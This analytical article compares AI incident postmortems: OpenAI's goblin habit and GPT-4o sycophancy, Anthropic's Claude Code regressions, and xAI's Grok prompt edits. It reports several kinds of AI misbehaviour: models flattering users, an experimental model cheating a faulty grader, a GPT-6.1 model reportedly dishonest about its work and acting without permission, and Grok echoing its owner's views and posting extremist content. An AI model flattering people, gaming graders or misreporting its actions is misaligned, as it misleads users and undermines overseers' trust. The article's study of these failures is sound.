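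The ban didn't end the problem. When a user posted a GPT-5.5 message about a "perf gremlin", an OpenAI engineer replied "I thought we fixed this sorry", according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026). The instruction that OpenAI describes applied only to Codex. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), published on 5 May, collects lines from ChatGPT such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." Its writer, like OpenAI, patched the training fault with instructions, rewriting his own custom instructions to demand a direct, factual style.

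None of this tests the training fix, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI made the fix. Only a model trained entirely afterwards could test it, and OpenAI wrote its account too early to include one.

### What "root cause" leaves out

OpenAI uses the phrase "root cause" for what it found in the Nerdy training. Its own account, however, contains at least seven contributing factors.

| Contributing factor | Repair OpenAI reports | What removing only the reward would leave |
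| --- | --- | --- |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Removed the reward | (This is the repair) |
| The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language | Retired the personality | A prompt that still invites some creature metaphors |
| A habit learned under one prompt spread to others | None | The same route for the next odd reward |
| Model answers went back into training data | Filtered out creature words | Old goblin answers that go on teaching the habit |
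| The rise in November didn't seem alarming | None | No threshold for looking into the next small oddity |
| No existing test or training metric flagged the habit | Built new tools for auditing behaviour | Reliance on users and staff to notice by chance |
| GPT-5.5's training began before the diagnosis | Added the ban in Codex | A finished model that still has the habit |

There is a good case for singling out the reward, because it was specific and OpenAI could remove it. If OpenAI had removed it before GPT-5.1, there might have been very few mentions of goblins to investigate. An engineer with a week to work on the problem should probably start with the reward.

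But by the time GPT-5.5 was in training, the goblins were also in the fine-tuning data, which could reinforce the habit even without the reward. Removing the reward would probably have been enough in November, but it no longer was by spring. OpenAI evidently saw this, because it also filtered the data, so its repairs were better than its wording. The filter still catches only creature words, though. If the model next develops a fondness for nautical metaphors, that habit could also spread through reused answers, and somebody would again have to notice it and persuade colleagues that it matters. The reward explains why the word was "goblin", but most of the other factors would apply to any word. This example illustrates safety researchers' objection to naming a single cause.

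### The update that flattered everyone

Sycophancy, the earlier fault, was more serious than the goblins, which were mostly harmless. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The updated model told users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it calling a joke business idea genius and suggesting an investment of $30,000. The model also praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

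By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the wording before and after. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the change as an "antidote" and blamed the original system message. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The suspicion was still reasonable, since a line in a prompt can make a product worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in 2026.

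If OpenAI had stopped on Sunday night, its patch would have hidden the cause. The model would have flattered people less and everyone would have had a plausible explanation, but the training that produced the fault would have stayed the same. Instead, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback took about 24 hours and reached free users before paying ones. A rollback works whether the prompt or the training is to blame, so it was the better mitigation while the company's own staff were wrong about the cause. It would have been a poor choice for the goblins, because going back to an older model would have meant losing everything else that was new in GPT-5.5.

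### Several rewards, none of them obviously at fault

OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said little more about the cause. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is much closer to a postmortem. Willison called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage report.

According to the second report, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

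A made-up example shows how this can happen even when every signal still measures what it did before. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If other signals reduce the main signal's weight to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

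The phrase "root cause" would fit sycophancy even less well than it fits the goblins. User ratings are the most likely cause, because people tend to like agreement, but OpenAI also considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company calls its account an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time or in pairs to see which mattered.

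### A warning that lost to the numbers

OpenAI was more candid about the review process in its second report. Before the launch, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. They were worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. It launched the new version based on the automated tests and user trial despite the expert testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

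The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. In such trials OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that flatters people should do well on that measure. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence in the review that didn't depend on users enjoying the flattery or on tests designed to measure other things.

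OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are better than a promise to adjust one reward, because they could also catch faults with other causes. But as published, none has a date, a named owner or a measure of success. Google's engineers and the hospital guide *RCA2* both call for these.

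The goblins were an early test of these promises, and the result was mixed. In November 2025, OpenAI included the words in a formal check because of a single researcher's impression. The expert testers' unease had not received that kind of attention. But the check led to no deeper investigation, and OpenAI later released GPT-5.5 although its staff had noticed the goblins in testing. Delaying a model over a few odd words would have been excessive, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promises.

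OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of reasons to block a launch. This doesn't prove that the promise led to the cancellation, but OpenAI's 2025 report said that the company had until then used tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches.

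### Whether the flattery came back

Sycophancy has become rarer in ChatGPT but has not disappeared. OpenAI's tests found it in 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 6% of GPT-5's, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The tests deliberately target sycophancy, so their results are not the rates in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o went through many versions, and the 14.5% figure may not apply to the one OpenAI withdrew.

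In September 2026, some users were still complaining that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion after its reporter ran five tests.

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. In a passage from May 2026 that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Губайловский reports that Stanford researchers followed known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half had faded, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

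Sycophancy has persisted since the April 2025 incident because developers still want models that people like, though no later update is known to have gone wrong in quite the same way. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) during the incident expected small gains from targeted repairs, and thought a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### What an operator can do about a trained habit

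If a company had built a support agent on the flattering GPT-4o, its logs would have shown the agent agreeing with customers too readily. The company could have added a sentence to the prompt such as "do not flatter the customer". But Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, considered system prompts too blunt to steer behaviour as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. She said in a public question session, summarised by VentureBeat, that OpenAI was relying more on changes in training.

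Zhao and colleagues tested how well a prohibition in the prompt can suppress a trained habit. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. An instruction to refuse cut this to 26.2%, but the model had accepted none before training. In another experiment, a prohibition did not help. They trained the model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test and that test ran without an error. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Results varied by about eight points between runs, so the two rates are effectively the same.

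Operators can use code to control some trained habits. A program can reject any reply that contains "goblin" and ask the model for another, which works however strong the habit is. A word search can't detect flattery, because the same praise can be deserved in one conversation and undeserved in another. A second model could judge the replies, but it may have learned the same tendency to agree.

VentureBeat suggests that companies may move to open models they host themselves, so that a supplier's update can't change their product overnight. Self-hosting protects against that, but the model still comes with whatever habits it learned in its original training.

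The most effective repair in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was a training penalty that grows as the model's answers under its default prompt drift away from those it gave before training. In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut Qwen's mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could in principle use it to keep a nerdy personality without spreading its vocabulary to other prompts. In the programming experiment, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept most of what it had learned. It solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before any. The researchers didn't need to identify the cheat first, so the method might also work on faults that nobody has diagnosed, but they tested it against cheating on only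 one small model with one faulty grader. An operator who fine-tunes an open model could add the same penalty.

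## An added instruction that lowered quality: Claude Code in 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 also left training with a habit that Anthropic wanted to curb. It wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but cost more. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026, it added a word limit to Claude Code's system prompt, and the agent got slightly worse at programming. Anthropic removed the limit four days later and explained the mistake, along with two others, in a postmortem on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

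### Three changes behind one complaint

Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had declined. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Reason for it | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Long thinking made the screen seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
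| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Resuming an old session was slow and costly | A bug cleared reasoning at every later turn |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 wrote a lot | Coding quality fell |

All three were in the harness. As Willison (2026) noted the day after the postmortem, the models themselves were not to blame.

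Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss in intelligence. It added several notices explaining how to switch back, but most people stayed on the default.

The second change had a software bug. A model's reasoning normally stays in the prompt, so its reasons for earlier edits are available at each step. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. Instead, the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every request from then on. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug got past human and automated code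 review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

Between 26 March and 7 April, a user might have had medium effort, the reasoning bug, both or neither. Users' reports therefore contradicted one another, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual mix of praise and complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic hasn't confirmed everything in her audit, but the symptoms she found are consistent with these problems.

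Only the first two changes overlapped, although InfoQ describes all three as overlapping. The word limit began six days after the reasoning fix and lasted four days, so it can't explain the problems users complained about in March. It is relevant here because it was the only instruction among the three changes.

### Why weeks of testing missed the harm

The new line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, "unless the task requires more detail". The exception covered only final responses. Like OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex, the line was meant to suppress a known trait of a particular model. Anthropic used it alongside changes to training and to how the product displays thinking. It tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions and felt confident.

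Anthropic doesn't explain how limiting what the model writes between tool calls can make its code worse. One plausible explanation is that this text goes back into the model's prompt, where it serves as working notes. An agent that has just found three problems in a file can hardly record them in 25 words. The agent can still use its separate reasoning, which makes the effect smaller, and short tasks need few notes anyway. If this explanation is right, a test set made up mostly of short tasks would have missed the harm.

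A test set can also be too small. Suppose the agent solves 70% of tasks without the limit and 67% with it. With 500 runs under each prompt, chance alone moves the difference between the two scores by about 2.9 points (one standard deviation):

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 500) ≈ 0.029

At the usual 5% threshold, that test would detect the loss about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take about 3,750 runs under each prompt, or fewer if the comparison pairs results on the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its tests, so "no regressions" may only have meant that any regression was too small for them to detect.

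### Removing one line at a time

During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations on a broader set of evaluations, deleting lines from the system prompt to see how each one affected the scores. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the word limit in the next release.

The postmortem doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of runs or make clear whether 3% means percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. If Anthropic had tried 20 lines on ten evaluations, it would have made 200 comparisons. If every line were harmless and each comparison had a one in 40 chance of showing a false drop, about five would show one. The same false drop is much less likely to appear in two models. If their results were independent, the expected number of such matches would be about one-eighth. The agreement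 between the models is therefore the best reason to believe the result. Anthropic didn't need much certainty to delete a four-day-old line, since the only downside was longer answers.

Ablation measures a line's effect in the presence of the other lines. According to Anthropic, the limit lowered quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, an outside record of the text in each release, lists more than 110 separate pieces of prompt text in Claude Code on 17 April, while the limit was in force. They included an instruction to keep responses short and concise, and another to give brief updates and concise summaries.

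Suppose that the request for concise answers doesn't lower quality by itself, the word limit by itself lowers it by one point, and the two together lower it by three. Deleting the word limit from the full prompt then recovers three points, and deleting the request for concise answers recovers two. These add up to five points, although only three were lost. A team therefore has to test a new line within the prompt where it will be used, and retest it when the lines around it change.

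InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. These may well have been the other requests for concise answers, which Anthropic hadn't promised to remove. The user wrote a hook to counteract the instructions before every edit, and thought the output improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence. If the user is right, the remaining instructions were also lowering quality.

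### The repairs, from gradual rollout to another line in CLAUDE.md

None of Anthropic's listed corrective actions rules out a harmful prompt line, and probably nothing could, because someone has to measure the harm first.

Gradual rollout is the strongest of them. Anthropic promises to release any change that might reduce intelligence to a few users at first and to wait before releasing it more widely. This limits the damage even when nobody knows what is wrong, and users without the change serve as a comparison group. But someone has to recognise in advance that a change might reduce intelligence. The word limit should have qualified, since Anthropic knew that writing more helped Opus 4.7 on hard problems, though the change that introduced the bug in clearing old reasoning might not have.

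A rollout also needs a measure sensitive enough to show a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, described three earlier faults that got past the company's tests even though it was already releasing changes to small groups first. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, but seven months later its tests had missed two of the three new changes.

Anthropic also promises to test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and to continue the ablations. Nobody has to choose which changes to test, which is an advantage over the rollout. The tests would have caught the word limit if they had included the evaluation that showed the drop. However, the postmortem doesn't specify what result would stop a release, and the tests can prevent a bad release only if some result would. By July, a code owner had to approve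 every change to the prompt, as Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026).

More staff will now use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the test versions many had been using. This makes internal testing more realistic, but people can't notice a 3% loss. Someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day and normally sees three fail would see one extra failure about every three days. Using the public version might not have exposed the reasoning bug either, because an unrelated display change suppressed that bug in most command-line sessions, even in the external versions that staff did test.

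Anthropic is improving its automated code review to catch bugs like that one. When it later gave two models the faulty change and the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and the postmortem gives no count of false alarms. The quality of automated review matters more as people read less of the code. By October, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, and Anthropic said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

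The weakest action is an instruction patch, in which Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model. Following it would have kept a limit written for a different model from being applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but it would not have prevented the same 3% drop in Opus 4.7. A build script that rejects any prompt line without a list of models would enforce this rule more reliably. Anthropic has since moved in that direction by giving each model its own system prompt.

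### Deleting four fifths of the system prompt

Three months after the postmortem, Anthropic made a much larger change, this time removing instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Shihipar, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older models kept the full prompt.

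One of his reasons is that the instructions contradicted one another. In records of Anthropic's own use, a single request could tell the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's request came from different people at different times. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to work through the conflict first.

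Other rules were too absolute. The old prompt told the agent to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Shihipar admits that this was wrong for some code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments without the rule. The new prompt tells the agent to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. Cat Wu, also on the Claude Code team, told Willison that the prompt had also instructed the agent always to verify changes to a user interface. This is usually good advice, but not when somebody only wants one phrase replaced. The model always received some instructions that, by her estimate, were right 90% of the time.

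Anthropic also cut examples, because newer models stuck too closely to them. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew as models got better at understanding them, and that prompts are now shrinking again.

Anthropic moved some of the missing text rather than deleting it. It put instructions for code review and verification into skills, which the agent loads when it needs them, and left instructions about tools in the tools' descriptions. Every session therefore starts with 80% less text, but nobody outside the company knows how many rules Anthropic deleted.

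Shihipar advises users to shorten their own files in the same way. A CLAUDE.md should describe the project briefly and devote most of its length to traps that the agent couldn't discover by reading the code. Longer instructions belong in separate files, and the /doctor command helps trim what is already there. Under this advice, users can still add a line after a failure, since many such traps come to light that way, but they shouldn't use the file to store every known practice.

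Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions to double-check work, because Opus 5 already does so unprompted and the reminders make it check too much. But the guide also recommends new instructions about answer length, task scope, progress updates, and when to hand work to subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). Its suggested wording on length asks for "focused, brief, and concise" responses and gives no word count. Anthropic says this wording effectively shortens answers but doesn't report how it affects coding.

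Anthropic has removed some rules from the prompt before and later restored them. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, which compares two versions from September 2025, shows that Anthropic softened a rule that answers be "fewer than 4 lines" and deleted a ban on unrequested comments. It suggests that training had made such rules unnecessary. By April 2026, the prompt again had a hard length limit and an instruction to avoid comments in code. By July, Anthropic had dropped the comment rule again for the newest models. The rule may have returned because a later model needed it, or because the first deletion was a mistake.

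### Three readings of "no measurable loss"

Anthropic's result fits three explanations, which predict different things about the failures that the deleted rules were there to prevent.

| Explanation | Older models without the rules | Newer models without the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules were never needed | No more failures than before | No more failures than before |
| Newer models no longer need them | More failures | No more failures than before |
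| The tests miss what the rules protected | Could go either way | More failures, of kinds that coding tests don't count |

Anthropic's account of the comment rule counts against the first explanation, at least for that rule. Its decision to keep the full prompt for older models also counts against it, but Anthropic may have done this out of caution, and it has published no figures for an older model running on the short prompt. Outsiders could run this comparison, since Piebald has logged prompt changes over 157 versions and offers a tool for replacing individual pieces of the prompt in an installed copy.

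OpenAI favours the second explanation. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every old instruction, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track and the same text can now make answers mechanical. For GPT-5.6, the company reports in a passage quoted by Willison that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and cut the total text processed by 41–66%. If those figures are right, the old instructions were doing harm. Two competing developers reached the same view, which is some evidence for it. But neither has shown that the long prompts ever helped the older models, so the figures would also fit if the prompts had always been too long.

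The third explanation is the most worrying, because Shihipar says the strict rules were meant to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. If an agent without a rule wrongly deleted something in one session out of 5,000, a test set of 1,000 runs would have an 82% chance of containing no such deletion. Even if one did occur, a coding test would count the task as solved as long as the code worked. When Willison asked whether the team had complete confidence that a change to the prompt improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team was still building tests for behaviour, as opposed to ability, and adding them as users complained. The word limit had also passed its tests. Anthropic had promised broader tests by July, so the later result probably deserves more trust, but it is still a result about coding.

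The rules may also have become redundant because another safeguard now prevents the same mistakes. Since March 2026, Claude Code has offered an automatic mode in which a second model checks the main model's tool calls before they run. If the second model blocks a bad deletion, a written rule against deletions adds little, even if the main model is no less likely to attempt one than earlier models were. Someone who runs the short prompt with such checks switched off would then be less safe than before, and tests run with the checks on would not reveal this.

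To decide between these explanations, a team would have to count the failures directly. For each deleted rule, it could build tasks that make an agent more likely to break it, such as one with a full disk and an old folder that looks disposable. It would run these tasks in a sandbox with older and newer models, with and without the rule, and with the other checks off. Like the forced timeouts in the refund example, such tasks let a team study rare failures with fewer runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, a team needs about 15,000 runs if the agent deletes the folder in one run in 5,000, but only about 60 if it does so in one in 20. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, in which several failures did not recur without their fixes, had a similar design but only three runs per version.

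Even a well-tested deletion can expose a hidden fault, as Anthropic found in 2025. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the software that picks each next word from the model's probabilities sometimes dropped the most likely word, so they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. A second fault in the same software, which the workaround had masked for eight months, then began to damage answers. This is the clearest case so far of a repair hiding a cause. The patch was code, but a line in a prompt could have the same effect. Anthropic now promises to roll out risky additions gradually, and the same approach would suit deletions just as well.

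## Repeated prompt changes in public: xAI's Grok in 2025

In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, twice posted extremist material on the social network X, and both times xAI blamed instructions in Grok's prompt. Grok has been part of X since December 2024. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes how users can call it into a public thread, where everyone sees its reply. xAI published Grok's prompts for part of 2025, so outsiders could compare the edits with Grok's behaviour.

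In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The company removed the line after people pointed it out, and Babuschkin called this proof that "the system is working as it should", Fortune (2025) reported. That same week, Grok 3 put Trump first when users asked who deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction against commenting on such cases and promised a permanent fix once it found the root cause.

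Three larger incidents followed.

| | 14 May 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Mid-July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Grok did | Raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler | Looked up Musk's posts before giving its opinion |
| Cause xAI named | An unauthorised edit to the prompt | A code change that added retired instructions | The model's reasoning about who it is |
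| Change to the prompt | Removed the edit | Removed the retired instructions | Added an instruction to form its own view |
| Other changes | Stricter review, constant monitoring, published prompts | Deleted old code, more testing and monitoring, a block on hate speech | Promised a fix to the model |
| Related failure later | Doubts about the Holocaust death toll the next day | Holocaust denial, still recurring in November | Extravagant praise of Musk in November |

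### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that people who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player got a long passage about South Africa. These replies stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

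xAI's explanation is believable because the failure was so narrow and repetitive. If the explanation is right, deleting the prompt line fixed the underlying cause, which OpenAI's ban on goblins did not do.

But xAI never published the edited prompt, as Kröger and Barkett note in *Don't Change My View* (2025), so nobody outside the company can test it. That makes it hard to tell whether the same edit also led Grok to question the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust on 15 May. The Decoder suspects it did, because Grok had mentioned scepticism towards mainstream narratives when describing its own instructions, but a model can describe its prompt incorrectly. The prompt that xAI published that month also included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority, according to Fortune (2025), yet by 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.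 A general instruction to be sceptical evidently wasn't enough to cause the problem.

Deleting the line did not address how it got into the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Reviewers had also missed the February edit. The promised checks on employees' edits were therefore more useful than the deletion, provided that software enforced them.

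### July: retired instructions that came back

On the evening of Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to the published prompt. One of them, quoted in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, was that answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was posting praise of Hitler. xAI deleted the line that night, and press reports connected it with the posts, including Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

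xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change elsewhere in the code had begun adding a set of deprecated instructions to the prompt, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted. They stayed there for 16 hours. The company ran ablations and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and another asked it to reply like a human and stay engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, according to xAI, Grok followed the thread instead of refusing.

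Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the repository's published history, so outsiders couldn't have found it there. The public record had instead led them to a plausible line that, by xAI's account, was the wrong one.

The timing supports xAI's account. The public edit came about 31 hours before the code change, but the posts peaked only after the code change. The line about politically incorrect claims also returned to the bot's prompt on 15 July, and no outbreak like that of 8 July is known to have followed. The lack of a known repeat is limited evidence, however, because xAI had by then announced that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, according to The Decoder. That block might have prevented a repeat whatever the prompt contained.

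xAI also described the fault as independent of the underlying model, which is harder to accept. An instruction to match the tone of a thread produces hate speech only if the thread contains some and the model is willing to write more. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online text that models learn from, in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk himself wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reports. He was trying to avoid both extremism and answers he considers too left-wing.

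The deleted prompt lines were probably one contributing factor, and the easiest to remove. Grok was still producing antisemitic content in November, in the form of Holocaust denial, according to The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*.

The incident also shows a risk of undeleted rules beyond those in the earlier evidence. xAI had stopped using these instructions but left them in the code, and an unrelated change reactivated them. A review limited to prompt edits could easily have missed that change. xAI deleted the old code and reran simulated versions of the threads that had triggered Grok's problematic responses, which is a form of counterfactual replay, but it published no figures for the replays or the ablations.

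xAI also promised better monitoring, as it had in May. By its own timeline, the fault began late in the evening, staff noticed it the next morning, and they switched the bot off that afternoon. Either the round-the-clock monitoring team promised in May wasn't working yet or it was slow.

### Searches for Musk's opinion

Grok 4, released the same week, had a problem that nothing in its prompt explained. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its log showed a search of X restricted to Musk's posts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the prompt called for sources representing all sides.

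Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. He suggested that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. The effect of changing the question's wording offers some support for this, since Grok drew on a range of sources when asked "who should one" support instead of "who do you" support. It also didn't look for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

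xAI later gave much the same explanation. On 13 July a developer's comment in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This is an ordinary instruction patch, because the cause was in the model. It was better documented than most, since the comment gave a reason for the rule and implied that xAI could delete it once the model was fixed. Chakrabarti's experiments suggest that such notes help later maintainers.

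Another patch dealt with an after-effect of the 8 July posts. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the name it had given itself that day. Willison (2025) records that xAI added a rule telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later appended "even when asked". The rule also discourages legitimate searches, such as when a user wants news reports about Grok. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reprint also tells the model to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that appear in search results. The July failure had left material online that could cause new failures, and xAI was responding by adding prompt rules one at a time.

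In November 2025 xAI again added an instruction not to rely on Musk's beliefs. Three days later, The Verge reported, Grok was posting on X that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The Verge's writer found nothing in the published prompt that clearly explained the praise, and the private chatbot gave the opposite answer about James. The cause was probably something specific to the X version, such as unpublished instructions, the posts it reads or a differently trained model. Read literally, the new instruction only forbade relying on Musk's beliefs, so it didn't rule out praising him.

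### Replaying old prompts and detecting unpublished ones

Because xAI had published its old prompts, The New York Times could run its own replay. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts from different dates. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but under the 6 July prompt it named the left. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

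A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The prompts evidently changed the political slant of Grok's answers, though not very precisely. xAI edited them on 6, 8, 11 and 15 July, which left little time to test each version before the next.

In June, Musk complained about Grok's answer on political violence and promised to fix it, and the 6 July edit followed. The timing suggests that his complaint may have prompted the edit, but the repository doesn't record who asked for an edit or why. The only account of what happened inside the company in February and May is xAI's own.

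A prompt history also doesn't cover training. In April 2025 Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls as well.

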